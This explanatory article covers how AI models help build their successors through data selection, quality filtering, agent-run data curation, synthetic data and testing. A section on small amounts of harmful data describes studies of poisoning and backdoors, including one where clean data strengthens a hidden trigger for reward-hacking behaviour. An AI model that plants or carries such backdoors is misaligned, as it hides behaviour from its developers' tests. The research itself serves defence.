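# How AI systems can help build their successors: choosing data, writing data, testing, red-teaming and release decisions

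## The steps in building a model, and who does them now

The Belfer Center at Harvard defines a large language model as a deep-learning model that learns from large bodies of text to generate and interpret text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models in a series of steps, from gathering raw text to deciding who may use the finished model. People once did nearly all of this work, but developers now give a growing share of it to their existing models, which write code for the next model, produce some of its training material, grade its answers and test it. When an earlier model contributes to a later one's data, training, testing or release, the later model is its successor.

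The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an overview of how AI systems help build AI, the *Technical primer*, on November 30, 2026. According to the primer, AI agents (models that can act over many steps with software tools) now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this delegation "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the case where the whole process runs without human intervention.

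ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models. That is how Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, could call it "a present phenomenon" early in 2026 (quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*), while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said some months later, "We are not there yet." The term is more useful in its narrower sense, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work in between.

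I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in a 1965 essay that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People disagree about whether current practice is the start of such a loop. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a much more modest view, in which AI tools change research about as much as spreadsheets changed work once done on paper.

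### What each step decides

Building a model starts with data. Engineers gather a very large collection of text, clean it, and choose which documents the model will learn from and in what proportions. This step, called data selection, largely determines what the model can learn and which languages and subjects it handles well. *Understanding AI*, a software developer's introduction to the field, sums up the risk of poor data as "garbage in, garbage out." Developers also add synthetic data, which is training material that a model has written or rewritten.

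Pretraining comes next. The model repeatedly predicts the next token across the whole collection, and after each round the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Most of the model's general knowledge and ability comes from this stage. Repeating it is expensive, so a fault in the data that nobody notices until later may be left uncorrected.

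Post-training shapes how the model behaves and how it solves tasks. In instruction tuning, the model learns from many examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training strengthens behavior that scored well. People cannot mark millions of attempts by hand, so developers often use an AI judge, a model that scores or compares outputs. If the scoring is badly designed, the model may learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

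An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, using a stated scoring method. It does not change the model directly, but it helps the developer judge whether the model is ready or whether the data or training needs repair. In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs and situations in which the model behaves badly, to find problems that fixed tests miss.

The last step is deciding whether to deploy the model. Developers may have committed in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards, wait or stop. Many models enter internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that made them, before public release. The internal date matters more than the public one for building the successor, because the new model can start working on it that day.

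A company repeats many of these steps on a small scale before it commits to a full-size model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and merge the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any point can hold up the rest. An OpenAI employee quoted in Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them.

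### Four degrees of handing over a step

An AI can "do" one of these steps in several ways. It may carry out work that a person has specified, propose what to do, judge a result, or make the decision itself, so that the pipeline moves on without a person's approval. The table gives an example of each for every step.

| Step | Carries out | Proposes | Judges | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Runs filters, writes examples | Suggests a new filter or mixture | Scores documents for quality | Fixes the final mixture |
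| Training | Writes training code, restarts crashed runs | Suggests a change of method | Scores the model's answers | Commits computing power to a full-size run |
| Testing | Runs the tests | Drafts new test questions | Marks the answers | Accepts the result as good enough |
| Search for failures | Tries thousands of hostile inputs | Suggests where to look | Rules on whether a reply is harmful | Ends the search |
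| Use or release | Compiles the evidence | Drafts a recommendation | Checks the evidence against the safety claim | Approves the model |

Errors tend to be harder to see toward the right of the table. A broken script usually crashes, but a wrong verdict from an AI judge looks just like a right one, so someone has to check a sample of verdicts by other means to find it.

AI systems are furthest along in carrying out work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Because Anthropic sets the goal and the measure beforehand, the exercise tests little besides execution.

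There is less evidence on proposing, but it is striking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

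Anthropic also looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, and another Claude judged the answers, these numbers are better for comparing one model with the next than models with people.

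Models already do a good deal of judging. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The reviewer is therefore useful as an extra check, but it would be a poor replacement for all the others.

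People still make the decisions, at least formally. OpenAI says its people choose the research priorities and which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in choosing the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. But a manager who reads only an AI's summary of the test results, and follows its verdict every time, is making the decision only formally. An outside examiner should ask what information the person signing off reviews.

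### How much of the work AI does

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers had for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Developers now hand over more of the work. In an earlier survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it.

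By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Line counts are also a poor measure of how much a change affects the successor model. A thousand lines of routine test code count for far more than a one-line change to the score used to train a model, even though the one-line change may affect the successor more.

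Staff surveys do not settle how much AI increases output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The independent evaluator METR (2026) had "significant issues" with how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier staff survey. It cited the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, as well as its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

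Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in mid-September 2026, gives a broader measure that is meant to show how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work at Anthropic in August. ABC News reported that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise.

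A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method in some detail. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 nodes at several levels, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part. A separate Claude grader rated each task on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The 26% in the title is the share of work rated AL4. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was rated "collaboration" or higher.

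The AL4 share had been under 1% in February. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from a governance research center, gives the comparison as 1% five months earlier. The rise is very steep either way, but the scale may account for part of the steepness. A task that Claude does jointly with a person adds nothing to the share until it reaches AL4, when it counts in full, so many small improvements can appear as one large jump. Claude also rated its own contribution, so any bias shared by the investigating model and the grading model would carry into the index. The level measures how closely a person is involved, not whether the task was plotting a graph or marking a safety test.

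OpenAI measures its agents' work by how long they run. In mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, total agent runtime was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, counting the agents that researchers start, the subagents those agents start, and everything that runs in parallel. The total includes time spent on dead ends. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

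In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) distinguishes code and agent hours, which are inputs to research, from progress in what models can do. That progress also depends on human work and computing power, and it becomes visible only once a model has the new abilities. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, which makes the record hard to interpret. How much faster models are improving therefore has to be measured separately. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks, too, may not reflect how far companies have automated their work or whether oversight can keep up.

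For a reader who wants to know which kinds of work have moved to AI, OpenAI's breakdown by phase is the most informative of these figures. The company sorted the tokens its coding agents produced using a classification from Epoch AI, which divides frontier AI research into six phases:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
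- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- **Analyze:** experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions

A single step in the pipeline, such as choosing data or preparing a test, can involve all six of these phases. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent output. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

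That last finding fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but a token count is weak evidence for it because planning takes few words. A recommendation to drop one line of research and double the computing power for another fits in a sentence, far fewer tokens than the code that follows from it. GovAI asks governments to require companies to report whether and how they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions, which would be more direct evidence.

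## Choosing what the next model learns from

The pool of text available for training is far too large for people to read. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe building a family of open English-French models at Inria, a French research institute. Their English web collection alone held 6.5 billion documents, which would take one person more than 12,000 years to read at one document a minute.

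Software therefore does most of the choosing. Some of it follows fixed rules, such as dropping pages in the wrong language or pages with repetitive text. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) reports that since 2024 the dominant way to judge quality has been to have a large language model rate a sample of documents, then use those ratings to estimate the quality of the rest. This approach comes from FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset filtered for educational value.

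### From a model's opinion to a training set

Gaperon shows the procedure with unusually complete figures:

1. A large model labels a sample. The Inria team gave 500,000 documents, half English and half French, to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The prompt asked for a label of low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness.
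2. A small classifier learns to copy the labels. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, and this one is small enough to run cheaply on billions of documents.
3. The classifier rates the whole pool. It handled about 20,000 documents a second, reading at most the first 512 tokens of each, and needed roughly 2,800 GPU-hours for the English collection.
4. The developer sets a cut-off. Keeping only English documents rated "high" left 1.9 trillion of 4.7 trillion tokens. The team then took a stricter cut, the top 10% of documents by score, which came to 651 billion tokens.
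5. The developer sets a mixture. Web text made up 70–80% of the early training data. Later phases replaced part of it with code, mathematics, instruction-style text and synthetic data.

The small classifier is there to save money. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, likewise explains that it filters with a very light classifier because large models judge well but cost much more to run.

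Gaperon's classifier reached an F1 score of 75%. F1 combines the share of documents given a label that deserve it with the share of deserving documents that receive it. The published error counts for 10,000 documents are easier to interpret. The classifier rated 2,630 of the documents "high", and the large model had given 1,930 of those the same label, so about 27% of what passed would have failed if the large model had judged it. Most of these errors were near misses, since the large model had labeled only 77 of the 2,630 "low".

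These figures only measure agreement with Llama, so a classifier with a perfect F1 would reproduce every mistake in Llama's labels. To find those mistakes, people have to rate some of the documents independently.

A small bias in the labels can noticeably change the training data. Suppose a topic makes up 10% of the pool and the filter keeps 40% of everything, close to Gaperon's rate. Out of 1,000 documents, the filter keeps 40 on the topic and 360 others, so the topic's share stays at 10%. But suppose the large model gives lower scores to the way people usually write about this topic, and the filter keeps only 30% of the documents on it. Then 30 documents on the topic and 360 others remain, and the topic's share falls to 30/390, or 7.7%.

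The topic has lost almost a quarter of its share, but the total kept has fallen only from 400 to 390, so anyone watching only the total will probably miss the change. If a second filter has the same bias, perhaps because a related model supplied its labels, running it on what is left cuts the topic's share to 5.9%. Comparing keep rates by topic, dialect and source would reveal the problem, as long as the topic labels don't come from the quality classifier.

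Data filters often favor some kinds of text over others. Idahl and colleagues point out that FineWeb-Edu's filter favors education, history and science over entertainment, business and travel. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers may remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language. A successor trained on the filtered data may handle such language worse, and a benchmark written in standard English would not show it.

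One remedy is to replace the single score with several labels. The propella-1 models label each document on 18 properties, including reasoning depth, commercial bias, intended audience and the presence of personal data. A developer can then keep a dense legal analysis that would score poorly as teaching material, or drop a clear lesson that is really an advertisement. The computation is manageable for a large organization. On 3,936 GPUs, the largest of the three models labeled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. However, that model was trained on labels from larger models, and its reported accuracy measures agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Separate labels make a bias easier to find, but the selection still depends on another model's judgment.

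### What a quality score rewards

Some developers skip the labeling and train the classifier to tell a small, trusted collection from ordinary web text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a filter only partly selects for resemblance to the trusted collection.

An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a document by how likely it is in the trusted collection divided by how likely it is on the ordinary web. If one type of page makes up 10% of the trusted collection and 5% of the web, its ratio is 2. If another makes up 1% of the collection and 0.1% of the web, its ratio is 10. The second type ranks higher, even though it is less common in the collection, because the ratio also rises when a page is rare on the web.

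Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of data. Accuracy on a set of school science questions generally rose as the selection tightened. But for most trusted collections, the models' ability to predict the trusted text itself improved at first and then got worse, in some cases ending below that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The filter helped mainly by removing bad text. The researchers also tested whether the score measures cleanliness in general and concluded that it is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject, so the filter's name overstates what it does.

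*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports an experiment on how much style alone can change the score. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. All three classifiers tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a five-point scale, and scores went up in all 26 subject areas. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages fell below a common cut-off in their original form but passed it after rewriting.

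Part of the fault lies with the large model that supplied the labels. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so 0.77 probably overstates the gap on ordinary pages. A developer can easily repeat the rewriting test on any filter before committing to a cut-off.

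Quality filters can also favor documents that contain the test questions developers later use to evaluate the model. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, among about 100,000 web documents and ranked all the documents with four quality classifiers. The classifier behind DCLM, a widely used open dataset, put every question from two of the benchmarks in its top 5%. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, any of those questions that have leaked onto the web become about 20 times as common in the training data as in the original pool. The successor then scores better partly because it was trained on the answers.

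DCLM's classifier probably ranked the test questions highly because it learned from question-and-answer text, which looks like an exam. Gaperon's own classifier, which defines quality more broadly, did not push them up in this way. An AI judge preferred the text written by Gaperon's models to that of comparable models, but Gaperon's models had lower benchmark scores. A team that compared filters by benchmark score alone would have picked a different one. To separate real ability from leaked answers, an examiner can search the training data for the test questions or use questions written after the data was collected.

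### Letting an agent search for the rule

In all of this, people still decide what kind of filter to build. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) hand that decision to an agent too. The documents come from ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million that Nvidia had already curated. A selection rule has to choose about 14.4 million of them, or 2.6%.

Each document has measurements such as its length, topic and format, how varied its wording is, and how well a small reference model predicts it. The agent writes a rule as a short program that uses these measurements. The system runs the program, draws 880,000 documents from its output and trains four small "proxy" models on them, identical except for their random starting points. The agent receives the average score and a summary of earlier attempts, then writes another rule. One proxy run takes about ten minutes on a single GPU, and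 the four run in parallel, so testing 200 rules one after another takes about 33 hours.

The researchers ran one search for rules that lower bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and another for rules that raise CORE, an average score over 22 tasks in common sense, reading and general knowledge. Agents based on three language models produced a total of 1,200 candidate rules, and the researchers then tried the best rule for each goal on larger models.

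The rule that did best on bits per byte fills a third of the budget at random. It then splits the remaining candidates into groups of three and takes the highest-scoring one from each group, after adding some random noise to the scores. Text scores higher if the reference model predicts it easily, but repetitive wording lowers the score, since boilerplate is also easy to predict. People can read this rule, so it is much easier to review than a classifier's internal numbers.

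The table compares each winning rule with plain random sampling, on the goal for which the search found it.

| Model size (parameters) | Bits per byte, random | Bits per byte, found rule | CORE, random | CORE, found rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.104 | 0.114 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.140 | 0.143 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.205 | 0.201 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
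| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.261 | 0.273 |

The margins over random sampling are small. On bits per byte, the lead is about 0.1% at the smallest model size. At 897 million parameters, the rule found for bits per byte does worse than random sampling, though the rule found for CORE still does better. At 1.3 billion, neither rule beats random sampling. The gains on CORE look larger but are not statistically significant.

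Random sampling was hard to beat here. Three human-designed filters, adapted to the same pool, all did worse than random on bits per byte at every size. The pool was already clean, and the test text came from it, so a random sample naturally resembles the test. A raw web crawl might leave more room for improvement. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one collection and no model above 1.3 billion parameters. For now, AutoData is good evidence that an agent can search for selection rules without help, but it offers only weak support for using those rules in a large model.

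The experiment also illustrates a general risk of searching on small models. A full-size training run is too expensive to repeat for every candidate, so the search relies on the candidates' ranking staying the same as models grow, which did not always hold here. A developer can check this by training models of two or three sizes on both the chosen data and a random sample of equal size, and seeing whether the difference in performance persists as the models grow.

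### Agents that run the whole loop

AutoData confines its agent to writing rules inside a fixed program. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives ordinary coding agents more freedom. In its benchmark, Curation-Bench, an agent uses a command line to inspect the data, write selection scripts and submit the result for training. The model, the training method and the tests stay fixed, and an automatic check rejects data that overlaps with the test questions.

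In the main task, the agent has ten attempts at choosing 10,000 of 665,000 examples that pair images with instructions, to train a model that answers questions about pictures. The model averages 28.8 over eight tests without this training and 37.1 after training on all 665,000 examples. The best-performing agent, Claude Code, averaged 33.7, against 32.5 for the best of ten random selections. Claude Code's selection achieved about 59% of the gain from the full dataset with 1.5% of the data, and matched a random selection of 100,000 examples.

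The agent's result is the best of its ten attempts, so some of its lead over the average random selection, which scored 31.9, is luck. The best random run is a fairer comparison, and the agent still beats it by 1.2 points. Of the five human-designed selection methods the researchers compared, the best three scored between 33.2 and 33.6, so the agent matched good existing practice without clearly exceeding it.

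The agents ran experiments reliably but were less good at trying new approaches. Fewer than ten of their more than 500 attempts crashed because of the agents' own errors. In one typical session, Claude Code first balanced the sources of the images, then spent most of its remaining attempts moving a few hundred examples from one source to another. Across sessions, only 27% of its attempts tried a new way of selecting data.

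Giving the agent a list of strategies or a set of research papers did not improve its best result. Requiring it to adapt a published method at every attempt raised the share of new approaches to 67% and the best score to 34.9. The best-scoring selection favored examples that were difficult for the model, after removing the very hardest, which were often noisy. The average score under this requirement was 34.0, and individual sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. Requiring the agent instead to justify each attempt with evidence from its own earlier runs produced better-supported reasoning but a lower average score of 32.9.

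Other systems let the agent look for data beyond a given pool. In *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches for outside datasets, cleans and combines them, and records what worked so that later attempts can build on it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the resulting model scored 31.0%, slightly above the 30.4% scored by the version that the model's own developer had post-trained. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

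Improving one score is also easier than improving several at once. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to collect post-training data for mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science over five rounds. After each round the agents saw results from one set of tests, while the researchers kept a second set hidden until the end. The paper compares six benchmarks of this kind and lists only its own as testing general ability with questions the agent never optimized against.

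On the hidden tests, the strongest system, Claude Code with Opus 5, gained 2.3 points on average, and the weakest lost 0.3. Medicine and code improved most, while mathematics usually got worse. The largest gain, in medicine, came partly from a model learning to end its answer with an option letter, which is formatting rather than medical knowledge. In seven of nine cases, the round with the best visible scores was not the last, so a developer who took the final model would have lost some of the progress. Saving every round's model and dataset avoids that loss.

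Agents also have persistent habits in choosing data. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the lists of datasets that two runs selected, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Two runs of the same agent overlapped by 0.24 on average, and runs of different agents by 0.07. The overlap was no higher when the runs used the same base model, which suggests that the agents' choices depended more on their own habits than on what the model needed. If one agent chooses data for several successors in a row, those successors may all inherit the same gaps.

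### What the scores leave out

The feedback in these experiments measures how well the trained model predicts text, answers questions and writes code. It does not measure whether the model is honest or how it responds to dangerous requests. If two selections of data score equally, an agent has no reason to prefer the one that leads to better behavior, and it may discard examples that matter for behavior because they do not raise the score.

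The agent's own results would not reveal this. A developer has to test the trained model's behavior separately and keep those tests out of the search, so that the agent does not tune to them too. Kang and colleagues recommend treating any dataset an agent has curated as a candidate that people or other programs must review. Their benchmark stores the script, the list of chosen examples and the scores for every attempt, so a reviewer can see what the agent removed and when.

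### Small amounts of harmful data

A skewed filter does damage gradually, through thousands of slightly wrong decisions, but very few harmful documents can have a large effect. In data poisoning, someone plants material that teaches a model unwanted behavior. The result is often a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger.

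The number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model can stay about the same as the model and its training data grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents supplied only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Researchers used to describe the danger as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison.

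Spot checks are therefore a poor defense. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, or roughly 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents. Filtering helps only if it removes those documents. A filter that discards 60% of the pool but keeps all 250 leaves the danger about the same, and a classifier that scores documents on style may well keep them if they are well written.

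Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a backdoor of practical use to an attacker might need more documents. In a related experiment with a trigger that switched the model's language, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. But backdoors can survive a great deal of clean text. Godey and colleagues planted harmless language-switching triggers in Gaperon's training data, and after two trillion tokens or more the two larger models still responded to them at least 98% of the time. They used 25,600 examples for each trigger, so the experiment doesn't establish how few are needed to create a backdoor.

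Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of suspect data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples that had little effect by themselves, then added clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the suspect examples gave old-fashioned bird names in reply to a user called Michael. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these alone wrote like someone from the 19th century in only 8.1% of its replies to Michael. When 20,000 modern bird names for other users were added, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

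The researchers think this happens because the model needs a contrast. When every example has both the bird question and the name Michael, nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the old-fashioned answer. Clean examples that include the question but not the name show that the answer goes with the name. Similar effects appeared in a simple image classifier and in a model trained on number lists written by another model. In the second case, the trait passed through lists that did not visibly contain it.

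The most worrying version paired each example of reward hacking with an instruction that asked for that behavior. When the model was trained only on these examples, it gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When such examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary instruction did not change, so a developer who tested only normal use would have missed the problem.

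Reviewing each dataset separately can therefore miss an unsafe combination, so the mixture itself needs testing. For example, developers can train one small model on the whole mixture and another on the mixture without the suspect source, then compare their responses to ordinary prompts and to prompts that resemble the training examples. It is unknown how often such combinations arise by accident. In these experiments, the suspect examples shared a feature that the clean ones lacked, and the effect was strongest when the suspect and clean examples were otherwise very similar. Mixing in unrelated instruction data weakened the effect.

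## Writing training data for the next model

Some kinds of text are scarce, however carefully developers select their data. Few people write out every step of a hard proof, and there is little text online in Bodo or Santali, two of India's smaller languages. Developers therefore use existing models to write the missing material. Researchers usually call the model that writes the text the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student".

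The practice began on a small scale. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Yizhong Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write about 52,000 more, along with responses. A simple program dropped tasks that were too similar to existing ones. GPT-3 followed instructions much better after training on this data.

Self-Instruct produced data for post-training, but developers now also write data for pretraining, which takes far more text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest efforts. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. That is about 40% as many tokens as in the 20-trillion-token mixture from which the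 developers drew Trinity Large's training data.

### Rewriting and translating real text

Most synthetic pretraining data starts from a real document. A model receives a web page and an instruction to rewrite it, say, as questions and answers or a clearer explanation, keeping the page's facts but using its own wording. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, a model rewrites each page as a Wikipedia-style article. The student model then trains on two streams, one of real documents only and one that combines the rewrites with the originals, in proportions the researchers set.

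The format of synthetic data matters a good deal. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods by generating over a trillion tokens. Text rewritten as tables, math problems, lists of common questions or tutorials consistently worked better than well-filtered web text or earlier kinds of synthetic data. The choice of real documents to mix with the rewrites also made a substantial difference, so developers still need to select data even when a model writes some of it.

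Rewriting lets a developer get more training data from documents that just missed the top grade. Nvidia used to rewrite only the web pages its filters rated highest. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it applied five rewriting instructions to the next tier down, using 110 snapshots of the web, and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also had Alibaba's Qwen3 32B rewrite all of its raw Python code and translate it into C++. Software then checked each rewritten Python file for syntax errors and poor style. These checks easily find broken code, but they can miss a program that runs and computes the wrong thing.

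Translation is harder to check by software. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains how Nvidia produced text in twelve Indian languages from English documents:

1. Google's Gemma 4 model translates a whole document, with instructions to preserve facts, formulas and formatting.
2. The same model compares the translation with the original and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
3. Translations that score at least 75 go into the dataset.
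4. Gemma rewrites the others, using the errors it has identified, and scores them again. Those that still fail are discarded.

People read only samples, which they use to improve the instructions and checks. Nvidia acknowledges that a model may favor its own translations, and any error that Gemma cannot recognize will remain after both scoring and rewriting. For ten smaller languages, a different model translated and Gemma only judged, so Gemma could not favor its own translations, but it could still miss errors. Speakers of a language can estimate how many bad translations get through by grading a random sample of the accepted ones.

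The two methods produced about 2.83 trillion tokens, but Nemotron 3.5 Super used very little of this. Its extra training on Indian languages used 100 billion tokens, of which 10 billion were a mixture of synthetic and natural text in those languages. Scores on five tests rose by between 5 and 10 percentage points. Because the mixture included natural text, it is unclear how much the translations contributed to the gain.

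Nvidia also reports a filtering mistake. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it translated web pages from nine languages into English and filtered them with its usual quality classifiers. After pretraining had begun, the team found that the classifiers were giving high scores to uninformative translations, such as advertisements and everyday conversations. The team then used a language model to remove about 10.6% of the tokens, and accuracy rose slightly in an internal comparison. Nvidia released the cleaned dataset publicly, but the model had already started training on the earlier version. Reading a few hundred accepted documents from each new source before training could catch this kind of mistake.

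### Questions with answers, and records of tool use

Other synthetic data consists of tasks. To make science questions for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia selected about 14 million advanced documents and ordered them so that every subject came up in turn. This let it use only the first 4.5 million and still cover a wide range of topics. A large Qwen3 model read each document and wrote a difficult question inspired by it, then answered the question in a separate step without seeing the document. This produced 4.3 million worked examples, or about 31.7 billion tokens.

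None of these steps compares the answer with a known correct one, so the student may learn some of Qwen3's mistakes. Developers can avoid this where software can verify the result, by keeping a math solution only if its final number matches the known answer, or a program only if it passes its tests. A correct result can still come from faulty reasoning, particularly when there are few possible answers. But the check is more trustworthy than a quality score because it does not depend on another model's rating.

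For training agents, developers need records of a model using tools over many steps. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, described a largely simulated approach in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. The company collected more than 3,000 real tools and used models to generate over 20,000 others. Models also simulated the users and the tools' replies, and an AI judge kept the attempts that met the requirements of the task. Simulation makes it easier to cover rare situations. However, if a simulated tool behaves differently from the real one, a model trained on these records learns to expect the wrong replies. A test that uses the same simulator will not show the problem, so some testing has to use real tools.

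Nvidia ran real code for one of its sets of agent records. Kimi K2.6 answered questions about videos by writing Python programs that inspected frames and measured objects. Nvidia kept an attempt only if the required tools ran successfully and the answer matched a reference. For free-form answers, Kimi itself judged whether the answer and the reference were equivalent, and had to report at least 90% confidence. This left 14,169 records containing 81,366 actions. A model trained with Nvidia's agent data for images and video averaged 54.8 on a set of visual tests, compared with 50.5 without that data.

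Such records can be a small part of the training data. They supplied 10% of the 65.4 billion tokens in the software engineering stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super's training. Most of the rest came from real projects, including reported bugs with the changes that fixed them. Nvidia excluded the tools' replies from the training target, so the model learned to choose the next action but not to predict what the tool would return.

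### Documents that teach intended values

Developers also use models to write material about how a model should behave. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model drafted answers, criticized each one against a written principle, and revised it. The researchers then trained the model on the revised answers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses it to write several kinds of training data, including texts that help a model understand the constitution, conversations where the constitution is relevant, and responses that fit its values.

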